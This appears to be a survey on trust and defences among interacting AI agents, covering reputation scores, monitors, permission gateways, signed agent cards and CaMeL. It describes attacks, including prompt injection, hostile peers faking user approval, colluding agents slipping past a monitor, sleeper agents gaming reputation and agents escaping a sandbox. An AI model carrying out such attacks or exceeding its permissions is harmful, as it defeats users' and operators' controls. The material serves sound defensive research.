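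The cooperation test probably overstates how much ordinary work suffers. All six requests sounded dangerous, such as a study of how industrial solvents poison aquatic life. An agent that has just read a warning may reject such a request but still carry out a routine literature search. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to accept unusual requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. They also used simple attacks, and an attacker who knew about the vaccines might evade them.

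### Newer defences and their costs

A newer comparison, *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), measured this loss on real programming tasks. Teams of GPT-5.4 agents worked on fixing software faults, and in some runs a compromised agent tried to insert a vulnerability. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 72% of the time. One defence had a separate, quarantined model read all tool outputs and pass on only summaries. This reduced the attack's success rate to 48%, but the share of faults the agents fixed in ordinary work also fell by 9.2 percentage points, from about 56%, because the summaries left out useful information.

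A monitor that judged each action before it ran did better on both measures. It reduced the attack's success to 12%, with no detectable loss of ordinary work. It wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks, but the agents recovered by trying another approach. A travel-booking agent might not recover so easily if a wrongly blocked message meant losing the last room. Requiring stronger evidence before blocking an action reduced false alarms from 27 to 3 but let the attack succeed in 30% of runs.

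The monitor did not help against two colluding agents, which succeeded in 30% of runs with or without it, because each agent's actions looked harmless in isolation. Hagag and colleagues used fixed attacks, so the defences would probably be weaker against an adversary that adapts.

Results from *HARP* (2026) also suggest that how much a defence impairs ordinary work depends on both the defence and the attack. Against collusion, a defence called IntegrityGuard stopped 88% of attacks but scored only 0.60 out of 1 on ordinary work, while ToolSafe stopped only 37% but scored 0.93. Against another class of attack, IntegrityGuard stopped 92% and scored 0.88 on ordinary work.

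Defences that stop nearly all attacks can differ widely in how many ordinary tasks they let an agent complete. In tests of prompt injection through tools, *AgentSys* (2026) compares its design with CaMeL, an earlier system that tightly restricts what an agent can execute. CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, while AgentSys stopped more than 99% of attacks and completed 64%. These attacks did not come from peers, so the figures may differ for a hostile agent in conversation.

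### One trust level for every request

Some of the trade-off comes from using a single level of trust for everything a peer says or asks. In the payroll example, a custodian with high trust might send the full list of salaries, and one with low trust might refuse to send anything. A custodian that judges each request separately can provide the total and withhold the names, and the project manager loses nothing. The travel agent can believe what the hotel says about its own price, give it the guest's name and dates, and refuse to pay in advance.

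Suppose an agent receives 100 requests a day, of which 90 are harmless and 10 ask for information it should not reveal. With full trust, it grants all 100 and reveals too much ten times. With no trust, it reveals nothing and refuses 90 legitimate requests. If it can sort the requests with 95% accuracy, it wrongly refuses four or five a day and reveals too much about once every two days. Sorting makes the trade-off much smaller but doesn't remove it, and a hostile peer would word its requests so that the agent sorts them wrongly.

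Tomašev and colleagues propose giving agents standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and requiring case-by-case permission, sometimes from a person, where a mistake could be serious. In *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) replace the single trust number with several and set a separate threshold for each capability, but they tested the idea only in a numerical simulation without language models. A gateway that blocks only unapproved actions, like the one in Boots's experiments, can also let approved work continue.

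Across trust levels, custodians in Xu and colleagues' study revealed too much in an average of 41% of exchanges involving emergencies or requests outside the normal task, compared with 20% when the seeker impersonated someone. An operator could therefore require extra checks for urgent requests from every peer without making agents more suspicious of routine ones.

A conflict remains when the task requires sharing sensitive information. The manager of the burning warehouse must either share the password or risk losing the gold, and dividing trust more finely does not remove that choice. The manager can only limit the damage, for example by changing the password afterwards.

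Separate rules for each kind of request can also miss harm that builds up over several requests, as with the growing payments in *SEA*. A peer could ask for a guest's travel dates in one message, home city in another and family details in a third, and each request would be harmless enough for default trust. An agent that applies a different level of trust to each request also needs a limit on what any one peer can obtain in total.

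## Can agents learn from experience whom to trust?

An agent that bases its trust only on the kind of request treats a hotel that has kept its promises for a year the same as one that appeared this morning. A reputation score, a number that summarises a peer's past conduct, lets the agent treat them differently. Online marketplaces such as eBay adopted reputation scores because a lawsuit between distant strangers often costs more than the goods are worth.

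### The beta model

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, based their score on statistics. After r good dealings and s bad ones, a peer's score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula gives the probability that a peer's next dealing will be good, assuming the agent initially considers every rate of good conduct, from never to always, equally likely. The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes how likely each rate is after the dealings so far.

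| Record | Score |
|---|---|
| No dealings, or a new identity | 0.50 |
| 18 good | 0.95 |
| 18 good, 1 bad | 0.90 |
| 18 good, 19 bad | 0.49 |
| 1 bad | 0.33 |

One betrayal after 18 good dealings lowers the score by less than five points, and 19 more good dealings would restore it to 0.95. The model treats the betrayal as a rare lapse because, as ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out, it assumes that each party's chance of behaving well never changes. That assumption suits an honest service with a steady error rate, but not a hostile peer that chooses when to fail.

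The score also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. A stranger and a peer with 100 good dealings and 100 bad ones both score 0.5.

### How a hostile peer can exploit its score

A peer can earn trust on small transactions and then cheat on a large one. Suppose the Lisbon hotel's booking agent honestly handles 18 bookings of 100 euros each, then asks the travel agent to prepay 5,000 euros for a conference group and keeps the money. Just before the payment, the booking agent's score is 0.95, so the travel agent might put the expected loss at 5% of 5,000 euros, or 250. If the booking agent planned the theft from the start, the expected loss was the full 5,000. Its score afterwards is still just above 0.9, so it could try again with any agent that requires 0.9 for prepayment. Abedini and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker that used the same approach, answering every warm-up question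 correctly before misleading its group.

A peer can also abandon a bad record and return under a new name with a score of 0.5. Peers with few good dealings benefit from this soonest. A peer with one betrayal and no good dealings raises its score from 0.33 to 0.5 by changing its name. The booking agent, with 18 good dealings, would gain nothing from a new name until its 19th betrayal.

When agents pool their reports, a hostile peer can create fake agents to vouch for it. Jøsang and Ismail's method adds up the good and bad dealings that all agents report. Ten fake agents that each report two good dealings would give a newcomer a score of 21/22, or about 0.95, before it has dealt with anyone.

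People used these methods long before AI agents did. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings through honest sales and by rating each other favourably. The sale fell through only because the buyer became suspicious.

### What the usual remedies cost

One remedy is to weight each dealing by its value, so that small dealings add little to an agent's reputation. If a 5,000-euro dealing counts as 1, each 100-euro booking counts as 0.02. The 18 bookings then add up to r = 0.36, and the booking agent's score is only 0.58 when it asks for the large payment. But an honest hotel would also need 900 small bookings to reach 0.95, instead of 18. The method also requires a monetary value for every dealing, and there is no obvious value for one that involves a guest's passport number.

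Weighting also makes switching to a new name more attractive. Stealing the 5,000 euros would lower the booking agent's weighted score to 0.40, so the agent would immediately be better off as a stranger.

Another remedy is to forget old conduct gradually. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the software multiplies r and s by 0.9 before it adds each new dealing. After 18 good dealings the score is 0.90, and one betrayal lowers it to 0.81, a fall about twice as large as without forgetting. But the effect of the betrayal also fades, and after ten more good dealings the score is back to 0.88. An honest peer also gets little credit for a long record, because its score can never exceed 11/12, or about 0.92.

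Emphasising recent conduct can also help someone ruin an honest peer's reputation. *LLM4Trust* (2026) tested language models as judges of trust in two networks of Bitcoin traders, and found that attacks aimed at recent ratings could push a model towards predicting distrust. A defence applied to the models' input improved their performance under these attacks by more than 13% on average.

Making identities harder to obtain discourages both new names and invented witnesses. Jøsang and Ismail leave this problem unsolved, since they assume that every agent proves who it is and can't change its identity. An operator might demand a deposit, or deal only with agents whose cards carry a known company's signature. A deposit of 500 euros would do little to protect a payment of 5,000, while a much larger one would keep out small honest hotels. A company can't change its name as easily as an agent can,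 but it can still change which agent operates under that name.

Operators can also discount reports from agents without a good record. In Jøsang and Ismail's version, a stranger's report has no effect, and one good report from an agent with five good dealings and no bad ones counts as 0.625 of a dealing. Invented agents must therefore deal honestly before their reports count. But reports from honest newcomers are ignored too, and an agent that deals honestly may still lie about others. An agent could instead rely only on its own experience, but it might have to be a victim before it learned anything.

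### Do language models use a peer's record?

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer mathematics and programming questions with the help of two peers. Over five earlier rounds, one peer had always been right and the other always wrong. To test whether the models used this history, the researchers swapped the peers' behaviour in the final round. Accuracy changed by no more than 11 percentage points in either direction, so the models were mostly judging the current answers and ignoring the history.

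The researchers then split the work into two steps. The model first saw only the history and wrote a profile of the peers, then used that profile to answer the new question. In one test, it had one reliable peer and three that gave subtly wrong answers. GPT-5.2's accuracy on difficult science questions rose from 92.5% without any history to 97.5% with the two-step method, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 90% to 100%. The test had only 40 questions, so these gains are two and four questions.

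Using the record also created a weakness. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' behaviour again, the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash fell by more than 40%. A model that has learned to follow reliable peers can lose a lot of accuracy when one turns hostile, while a model that ignores reputation loses little. The researchers warn of this risk and leave changes in reliability to future work.

*DynaTrust* (2026) addresses sleeper agents, which cooperate before they attack. It continually updates a trust level for each agent and gives trusted agents more weight in group decisions. Trust changes somewhat gradually, which should keep an honest agent from losing too much trust over one bad result but could also slow the response to a betrayal.

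### Identifying an adversary is not enough

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested whether trust formed in one negotiation improves the next. In their framework, TASMAN, five agents represent the parties to a project, such as a delivery company and a residents' group, and negotiate over five issues with four options each. The agents take turns proposing a complete deal, which passes if at least four of the five, including the proposer, accept it.

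Each agent privately scores the options and has a minimum score below which it prefers no deal. One agent, the adversary, secretly wants the talks to fail and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. Every game has several deals that would satisfy all four honest agents, who could pass any of them without the adversary's support.

The same five agents played 20 games in a row. After each game, they read the public record and updated their private trust scores for one another. Only these scores carried over to the next game. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores. In the beta method, the model counted good and bad acts, such as keeping or breaking a commitment, and software applied the beta formula with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the rubric method, the model combined five fixed measures, such as how often a party's vote helped defeat a deal by the narrowest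 margin. In the free-form method, the model chose its own criteria. The main results come from two models released in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast.

The agents usually identified the adversary. In groups with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave it their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game. Over all 20 games, the beta method identified the adversary in about 90% to 95% of assessments with either model. Results for the other methods varied more between models. The free-form method reached 98% with Gemini but only 75% to 89% with Grok, while the rubric did better with Grok.

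With the beta method, honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, but the adversary's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51 because the other agents recorded little evidence against it. An honest newcomer would have had about the same score as the adversary, so if the experiment had allowed new identities, the adversary would have lost almost nothing by taking one.

Accurate scores did not reliably lead to more agreements. The table shows the share of games that ended in a deal, and the ranges cover the three methods.

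| Model and group | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0% to 53.0% | 45.0% to 50.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0% to 46.5% | 50.5% to 53.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0% to 48.5% | 42.5% to 52.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5% to 45.0% | 58.0% to 68.5% |

Agents that received only the trust scores did not reach significantly more deals than agents without them. This is largely because the voting rule let a deal survive one rejection but not two. Once the adversary rejected a deal, a single honest agent could defeat it by holding out for better terms. With two hard bargainers, a deal acceptable to every honest agent failed this way in around 90% of Gemini's failed games with trust scores and up to 48% of Grok's. The agent that held out had usually identified the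 adversary, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that its own vote was decisive. Some agents reasoned that the deal would fail anyway because the adversary opposed it, so their own vote made no difference.

Instructions on how to use the scores helped Grok. To test whether they worked by improving the scores themselves, Sarker and colleagues gave instructed agents the scores that uninstructed agents had formed. In groups with one hard bargainer, the rate of agreement was still 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than with scores alone, so most of the gain came from using the scores better. The information in the scores also mattered, because the same instructions with random scores produced no significant improvement over having no scores. Gemini mostly ignored its scores when it cast a deciding vote, and the instructions made little difference.

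Starting with low trust did little harm in this setting. When Grok's agents used the free-form method and began with trust scores of 0.1, they identified the adversary 14 percentage points more often than when they began at 0.9, with no clear change in agreements. But the parties never changed, so the test did not measure whether low initial trust would lead agents to reject honest newcomers. The adversary also tried to block agreement in every game. The scores would have faced a harder test if it had cooperated for ten games first.

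### Judging a message by a model's attention

An agent may have to judge a stranger's first message before the stranger has built a reputation. In *To trust or not to trust*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) looked for warning signs inside a language model as it reads a message. Components called attention heads give each earlier token a weight, which affects how much that token contributes to the model's processing. They found that untrustworthy messages tended to receive more attention than benign ones, and that different faults activated different heads.

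Their method, A-Trust, uses the small model Llama 3.1 8B to read each message along with the task and the earlier conversation. For head h in layer l, it combines the weights a₁ to aₙ on the message's n tokens into a geometric mean:

A(l,h) = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)^(1/n)

It then averages these values over the model's 32 layers, leaving one number for each of 32 heads. Six simple classifiers use these numbers to estimate the probability that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written. The software blocks the message if any probability exceeds its threshold. The researchers trained the classifiers on examples from a set of more than 20,000 messages, in which each faulty message had only one of the six faults.

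A-Trust was tested on four sets of tasks, with four attacks and three ways of connecting the agents. It flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages, and about 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. A language model asked to rate the messages caught only 50% to 68% of the malicious ones.

Blocking the flagged messages reduced the harm but did not eliminate it. When agents in a chain answered physics questions, their error rate was 42% without an attack, 63% when an attacker inserted errors into one agent's messages, and 47% when A-Trust filtered those messages. The filter also raised error rates when there was no attack. He et al. put this loss of accuracy below 2%, but their results show error rates rising by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points.

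The researchers also used the flags to build a record for each agent. The software removed an agent if more than 80% of its messages over the last 20 questions were flagged as faulty. This removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but the malicious agents attacked persistently. If the filter caught 85% of hostile messages and wrongly flagged 8% of honest ones, an agent that attacked in half of its messages would have about 47% of them flagged and would usually stay. A booking agent that stole once after 18 honest dealings would be even less likely to be removed. He and colleagues argue that their records would expose an agent that first builds up trust, but they did not test such an agent.

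The method was weakest on factual accuracy. The threshold that caught 91% of false messages also flagged 33% of messages without a factual fault, so the researchers sent uncertain cases to another model with access to Google Search. But a search can't show whether the Lisbon user agreed to pay in advance. None of the six faults concerns permission, so a clear, relevant and well-written request for payment could pass even though the user had ruled out paying in advance.

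### Permissions that depend on trust

Nipu and colleagues tie trust scores directly to what an agent may do. Their Trust-Gated Capability Control scores each agent on five layers, which cover the reliability of its claims, its behaviour, how well it keeps to its role, its social accountability, and its compliance with institutional rules. Each score comes from a version of the beta model that gives less weight to older conduct and can count failures more heavily than successes. If each failure counts three times, the score of an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at 0.75, and that of an agent that passes 30% settles at about 0.13.

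The layers depend on one another, since an agent that is often wrong can't be relied on just because it is agreeable. The controller therefore reduces a layer's score Tₗ when any earlier layer k that it depends on has a low score Tₖ:

T̃ₗ = Tₗ × Πₖ (1 − Cₗₖ(1 − Tₖ))

Here Cₗₖ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly layer l depends on layer k. With a dependence of 0.5, a fall in the reliability score to 0.125 would reduce a behaviour score of 0.75 to 0.42. The controller then combines the adjusted scores:

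Φ = (Σₗ αₗ T̃ₗᵖ)^(1/p)

The weights αₗ add up to 1 and shift towards whichever layer has recently caused the most harm. A negative p keeps the combined score close to the lowest layer score. If an agent scores 0.75 on four layers and 0.125 on reliability, an ordinary average would be 0.625. With equal weights and p = −6, the combined score is about 0.16, before any reduction for dependence.

Each capability, such as sending a message or making a payment, has a minimum combined score and may also have minimums for particular layers. The controller checks the agent's scores at every step and withdraws permission for a capability as soon as a score falls below its minimum. Nipu and colleagues suggest using this rule to issue short-lived access tokens under MCP or A2A.

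Their simulation had a single agent, and the software randomly generated its passes and failures. The agent was reliable on every layer for the first 80 steps. After that, its claims were reliable only 30% of the time, while its behaviour remained agreeable. Over 400 runs, the controller withdrew a high-risk permission an average of 3.1 steps after this drop. A controller that looked only at behaviour would have left the permission in place.

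Nipu and colleagues conclude that their method breaks the trust-vulnerability paradox that Xu and colleagues described, but their proof supports a narrower claim. If an agent fails on a layer that all the others depend on, and the checks on that layer detect the failure, good behaviour can't preserve the agent's most sensitive permissions because of the way the controller combines the scores. A hostile peer that makes accurate claims gives those checks nothing to detect until its one large theft, and 3.1 steps may be long enough to make a payment.

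The simulation also doesn't measure the other side of the trade-off, how much useful work honest agents lose. With its settings, three steps at the lower reliability would typically reduce the reliability score only from about 0.75 to 0.68. The combined score was therefore probably close to the threshold of 0.55 before the agent changed. If so, an honest agent could lose its permission after a short run of bad luck. Nipu and colleagues do not report how often that happened. They measured neither completed tasks nor disclosed information, so their evidence does not establish that the method avoids the trade-off.

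## Which checks still hold when a trusted peer is hostile?

A reputation score can't stop the first theft by a peer with a clean record, so an operator also needs checks that work the same way whether the peer is honest or hostile. Some of these checks verify who sent a message, and others limit what an agent can do after a peer has persuaded it.

### Signed agent cards

The publisher's software signs an agent card by converting it to a standard form, computing a signature with a private key and attaching the signature to the card. A client agent's software rebuilds the standard form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed the card since it was signed, the check fails. This should stop an attack Ghumare describes, in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address where the client sends its work.

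In A2A 1.0, signing is optional, and verification is recommended but not required. According to the A2A Project, publishers "may" sign their cards, and clients "should" verify at least one signature before trusting a card. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, explains that developers have to turn on signing and verification separately. If an operator does neither, the system still works but doesn't check cards.

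A valid signature also may not show that an agent card came from the expected source. The signature can include a web address from which A2A lets the client fetch the public key. An attacker who replaces the whole card could sign the replacement with a new key and give that key's address. The check would succeed, but it would only show that the card came from whoever holds the new key. A client can avoid this by keeping its own list of trusted keys, which A2A also allows.

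A2A requires less checking by clients than by remote agents, even though the remote agent is the attacker in session smuggling. A remote agent must authenticate every incoming request under the requirements it has declared, while a client only "should" check the certificate that identifies the remote agent's server.

Unit 42 recommends signed cards against impersonation but acknowledges that they don't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. In *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents, describes a "badge" that wraps an agent's card in a credential. Another organization can check the badge without an earlier relationship, but it still has to decide whether to trust the issuer.

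### Access tokens

An agent often proves that it may use a service by presenting an access token, a string that an authorization server issues, usually after the user consents. The token carries named permissions, called scopes, such as permission to read files. Anyone who holds an ordinary token can use it until it expires or someone revokes it.

Authorization is optional in MCP, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets rules for servers that support it over the web. Each server must check that a token was issued for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other token. Otherwise, a hostile server could use a token it had received to act as the user on another server. According to the security considerations from Model Context Protocol (2026), this protection depends on whether the authorization server can tie a token to one recipient.

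MCP clients should request only the scopes they need. But when an operation needs another scope, the client requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one, so that the user doesn't have to approve the same things repeatedly. As a result, an agent that published a notice on Monday may still have permission to publish on Tuesday, when a hostile peer asks it to.

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) compared MCP, A2A, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols*. They scored 12 weaknesses by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 3. They found that A2A sets no strict expiry for tokens used in sensitive operations, and that its tokens typically grant more access than an agent's work requires. MCP lacks fine-grained permissions, which leaves each server to add its own. Agora's design assumes that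 agents cooperate. ANP lets agents prove their identities cryptographically, but they describe their own abilities, so a hostile agent can still exaggerate what it can do.

The ratings come from reading the protocols' designs, not from attacks or incidents. The comparison also describes A2A before version 1.0, but the criticism of A2A's tokens still largely applies because version 1.0 leaves the rules for authorizing a request to whoever runs the remote agent.

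Identifiers can also act as credentials. MCP has an extension for long-running tasks, and the security company Mindgard (2026) notes that its text doesn't mention authentication or ownership. The extension lets a server accept a task's identifier as sufficient proof of the right to that task's stored data, so an agent that repeated the identifier to a peer could give the peer access. Under A2A, the remote agent must also check the caller's rights, so knowing the identifier should not be enough. Ghumare also advises remote agents to give the same answer for a task that doesn't exist and one the caller may not see, so that nobody can find valid identifiers by guessing.

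### When every peer is who it claims to be

Boots tested how much perfect authentication helps. The test used the same small model, Qwen3-4B, and the same two briefing tasks as the experiment on earlier agreements. In all 480 episodes, the software had authenticated every peer, and the coordinator could see what the user had permitted.

The experiment compared three levels of information. At the lowest level, the coordinator was told only who had sent each message. The provenance condition also showed where each claim came from and the original sources behind it. In the condition with evidence and scope checks, the coordinator received instructions to check the evidence and the permitted actions, and results from trusted software that had already compared the claims with the records. Each condition had 80 episodes with a misleading peer and 80 matching episodes without one.

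| Condition | Unauthorized requests under attack | Legitimate tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated sender | 38 of 80 (47.5%) | 80 of 80 |
| Provenance | 61 of 80 (76.25%) | 80 of 80 |
| Evidence and scope checks | 12 of 80 (15%) | 80 of 80 |

Adding provenance made the coordinator much more likely to exceed its permissions, but Boots could not establish why. The list of sources may have made the brief look ready for release, or the extra text may have distracted a small model from the user's limits. The result applies to one way of displaying provenance, and the same records can still help agents repair reports after a false claim has spread.

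The evidence and scope checks worked far better, with no loss of legitimate work in these episodes. Half of the legitimate tasks required the coordinator to request an approved release, so it could not have scored well by refusing every release. Boots had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five percentage points. With 80 successes out of 80, the true loss could be as high as 4.58 points by a cautious estimate, which is within that limit.

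The last condition combined new instructions with the results of trusted checks, so it is unclear which part helped. Every violation in the experiment was an unauthorized request, and the coordinator never accepted an unsupported claim in any of the three conditions. The improvement was therefore in respecting permissions, which suggests that the instructions about scope accounted for much of it. Testing those instructions alone would show how much they contributed.

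The remaining failures also varied by task. The coordinator exceeded its permissions in 11 of 40 event briefs but only 1 of 40 resource briefs, so the 15% average is a poor guide to any particular task.

In a separate test, Boots compared a peer that sent fixed messages with one that could adapt to the coordinator's replies. The coordinator committed a violation in all 30 episodes with each kind of peer, so adaptation could not raise the total. But the coordinator accepted an unsupported claim in six episodes with the adaptive peer and one with the fixed peer. Better instructions may therefore protect less against a peer that can respond to them.

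In the defence experiment, a gateway blocked every unauthorized request, so none led to a release. The gateway is ordinary software that sits between the agents and the action.

### Permission outside the model

Boots's gateway compared each request with a record of the user's permission. The record showed whether the user had approved anything, which actions the approval covered, which agent could carry them out, and when the permission started and ended. In one example, a peer said the release was approved, but the record showed no approval and an empty list of actions. The gateway used only the record, so the peer's wording could not affect the result.

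Boots bases this design on two principles that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions its current task needs. Complete mediation means checking every attempt to use a permission, not just the first. With both in place, the system doesn't have to decide whether a peer is trustworthy before each action, because a trusted peer's request goes through the same check as a stranger's.

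AGNTCY distinguishes permissions that belong to an agent from permissions that belong to a task. Its software already enforces the agent's permissions. An administrator writes rules that allow an agent to use a tool, deny it or require approval. The software checks these rules at every call, so an administrator can withdraw a permission without waiting for a token to expire. But the agent has the same permissions in every task, including tasks where it doesn't need them.

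A permission tied to a task would be much narrower. AGNTCY's example names the user, the agents acting for that user, the task, one action (restarting), one service and an expiry time. It would stop working when the task ended. AGNTCY doesn't issue such permissions yet, and it has an interest in promoting its own identity software, but the gap it describes is real. A working draft of the A2A specification explicitly leaves undefined what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how someone can revoke it.

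To check a request, ordinary code must also be able to identify what the agent is asking for. A call to an MCP tool includes the tool's name, which the code can look up in a list. An A2A message is mostly free text, with no field for the skill the sender wants to use, so the remote agent has to work out the request from the wording. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the client declares the intended action and what it will affect. The remote agent could then refuse work outside the declaration. The declaration could only reduce the sender's permissions, because otherwise a hostile agent could use it to claim new ones.

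An agent should delegate no more authority than it has. The IETF Internet-Draft *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (June 2026) applies this rule to a group of agents working on one task. The group's permission limits the resources, operations and number of uses, and no member's permission can be broader. The draft is a proposal, so developers can't assume other organizations' software will support it.

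These checks all depend on agents being unable to bypass the software that enforces them. AGNTCY cites a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their sandbox and reach Hugging Face's production systems. AGNTCY uses the case to argue for permissions tied to tasks. Such permissions would have limited which credentials the agents could use legitimately, but they can't constrain an agent that has escaped the system enforcing them.

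### Following a request to publish

Suppose a user asks a coordinator agent to draft a brief about an event but does not permit it to publish anything. The coordinator delegates the drafting to a writer agent, which delegates fact-checking to a hostile agent at another company.

At each delegation, the software gives the next agent only those permissions that it requests and the delegating agent already has:

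Gₖ₊₁ = Gₖ ∩ Rₖ₊₁

Gₖ is the set of permissions agent k has, Rₖ₊₁ is the set the next agent requests, and ∩ means the permissions that appear in both.

| Agent | Permissions requested | Permissions received |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Read records, read draft, edit draft | Read records, read draft, edit draft |
| Writer | Read records, read draft, edit draft | Read records, read draft, edit draft |
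| Fact-checker | Read draft, publish | Read draft |

The fact-checker asks for permission to publish but doesn't get it, because the writer has none to give. If it calls the publishing tool anyway, the gateway refuses. The fact-checker then tells the writer that the brief is verified, that the user has approved it, and that the writer agreed earlier to see the work through. The writer believes this and calls the publishing tool itself. The gateway looks up the writer's permissions for this task, finds no permission to publish, and refuses again.

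The writer could still ask the coordinator to publish. This is how a confused deputy usually arises, since the coordinator trusts the writer and may have more authority. Here the coordinator has no more authority than the writer, so when it calls the tool, the gateway refuses a third time. All three agents may now believe that the user has approved publication, but only the user can add the permission.

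The result would be different if permissions belonged to agents. If the coordinator had published a newsletter the week before and still had a general right to publish, the fact-checker's request would succeed on the third attempt, just as an outsider could use text to exploit adk-bot's collaborator status in Google's repository. The scopes that MCP clients accumulate could have the same effect.

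The operator also has to define publishing as any action that lets outsiders read the draft, whichever tool performs it. If the draft is in a folder that outsiders can read, editing it amounts to publishing it. An email tool could also send the text out. Every tool that can release the draft needs the same check.

Even then, the fact-checker has read the draft and could use its own tools to post it on its own website, without sending any request through the user's gateway. The only technical protection is to withhold the draft or share only the claims it has to check.

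### Asking the user through another channel

Sometimes the user would want the brief published but hasn't said so. Under A2A, an agent that needs permission can pause its task and pass the request to the agent that assigned it, which can do the same, until the request reaches a person. The A2A Project recommends sending any resulting credential directly to the agent that needs it, because if it were sent back through the chain, every agent along the way could read it.

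Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence against session smuggling, provided that the model can't influence the channel used to request it. The software can request approval in a fixed part of the application or through a push notification. AGNTCY's software already does this similarly, by sending a notification to a registered device that shows which agent is calling, what it is calling and which tool it is trying to use, then waiting for the user's answer.

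Agents must not be able to write either the approval request or the user's answer. If they can write the answer, a hostile agent can forge approval, as an attacker could through the flaw in Google's Agent Development Kit. If they can write the request, a hostile agent can mislead the user, because A2A normally requires an agent that pauses for authorization to explain what it needs. The approval screen should instead take its details from the tool call, for example "Publish the spring event brief on the public website". The user could then see that this is a request to publish even if an agent had described it as a formatting check.

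A separate channel doesn't help if the user approves requests by habit. Neither Unit 42 nor AGNTCY reports how often people approve harmful requests, so the size of the problem is unknown. Suppose a user receives 40 requests a day, reads one in five carefully and approves the rest without thinking. A single harmful request would have an 80% chance of approval even if the user caught every harmful request they read. If the operator reduced the number to four a day and the user then read three in four, the chance would fall to 25%. A hostile peer could raise the chance by causing many harmless requests before the harmful one.

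Code can reduce the number of approval requests by refusing what the user has already ruled out and allowing what they have already permitted, so the user decides only the remaining cases. Approval works best for questions the user can answer from memory. For example, the user knows whether they want the brief published but may not know whether the venue's stated capacity is correct.

### Google's reference design

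Saboo and Dong (2026), in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, combine several of these checks in a sample agent that handles refunds. A zero-trust system doesn't treat any component as safe just because of its position in the system or an earlier login. Saboo and Dong extend this approach to the model itself, which they assume someone can trick.

In one example, a customer with a damaged $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run code that would reveal the host computer's settings. The design has three layers of protection.

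The refund agent signs every change it makes to the database with its own key. The database accepts only changes with a valid signature, and a separate audit can later detect any altered entry. This would stop another program from changing a $149 refund to $10,000, but if someone persuaded the refund agent itself to make a $10,000 refund, the database would accept it because the signature would be genuine.

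Any code the agent writes runs in a sandbox with no network access, 64 megabytes of memory and a five-second time limit, so it can calculate a refund but can't send the company's secrets elsewhere.

A gateway applies fixed rules to the model's input and output and to database commands. One of the sample rules, a list of suspicious phrases, misses the article's own example of an attack because the customer words the instruction slightly differently. The rule on refund amounts would still block a command to refund $10,000, but it only looks for the text "149.00", so a command that mentioned the correct price anywhere would pass. A production system should read the amount as a number and compare it with the order.

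Saboo and Dong report no success rates, and their attacker is a customer, not a peer agent. The rule on amounts should still help against a peer, since it depends only on the refund, not on who asked for it. The Lisbon user's operator could use a similar rule to reject any hotel payment due before arrival.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

The gateway acts after a model has decided to do something harmful. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces CaMeL, which is designed to keep untrusted text from affecting that decision. Schneier's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) highlights that CaMeL treats language models as untrusted parts of a secure system instead of relying on them to police themselves.

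CaMeL divides the work between two models. One reads the user's request and writes a short program that specifies which tools to use and in what order. It is never given the text of emails, web pages or other outside material. The other model reads that material and extracts values from it, such as a date or a price, but can't use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this information against security policies before each tool call.

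Suppose CaMeL handled the Lisbon booking. Its program might get a price from the hotel, compare it with the user's budget and reserve the room with nothing due in advance. The hotel's demand for immediate payment would reach only the model that extracts the price. That model could return a false price, but it could not add a payment to the program.

The labels protect against a different problem, in which a requested action has the wrong details. Aktagon's *CaMeL* (2026) gives the example of a calendar invitation where hidden text replaces a participant's email address with an attacker's. The user asked for an invitation, so the program includes one, but the policy blocks it because the attacker has no right to see the event's details.

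On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks in banking, travel and office work, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, successful attacks fell from 300 to zero. Visual Summary's *CaMeL* reports that the test included 949 attacks and that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many tokens.

The amount of work lost is less certain than these figures suggest. In the *AgentSys* comparison described earlier, CaMeL completed only 30% of tasks. The difference may come from the models or the test setup, so an operator would have to measure the loss on their own tasks.

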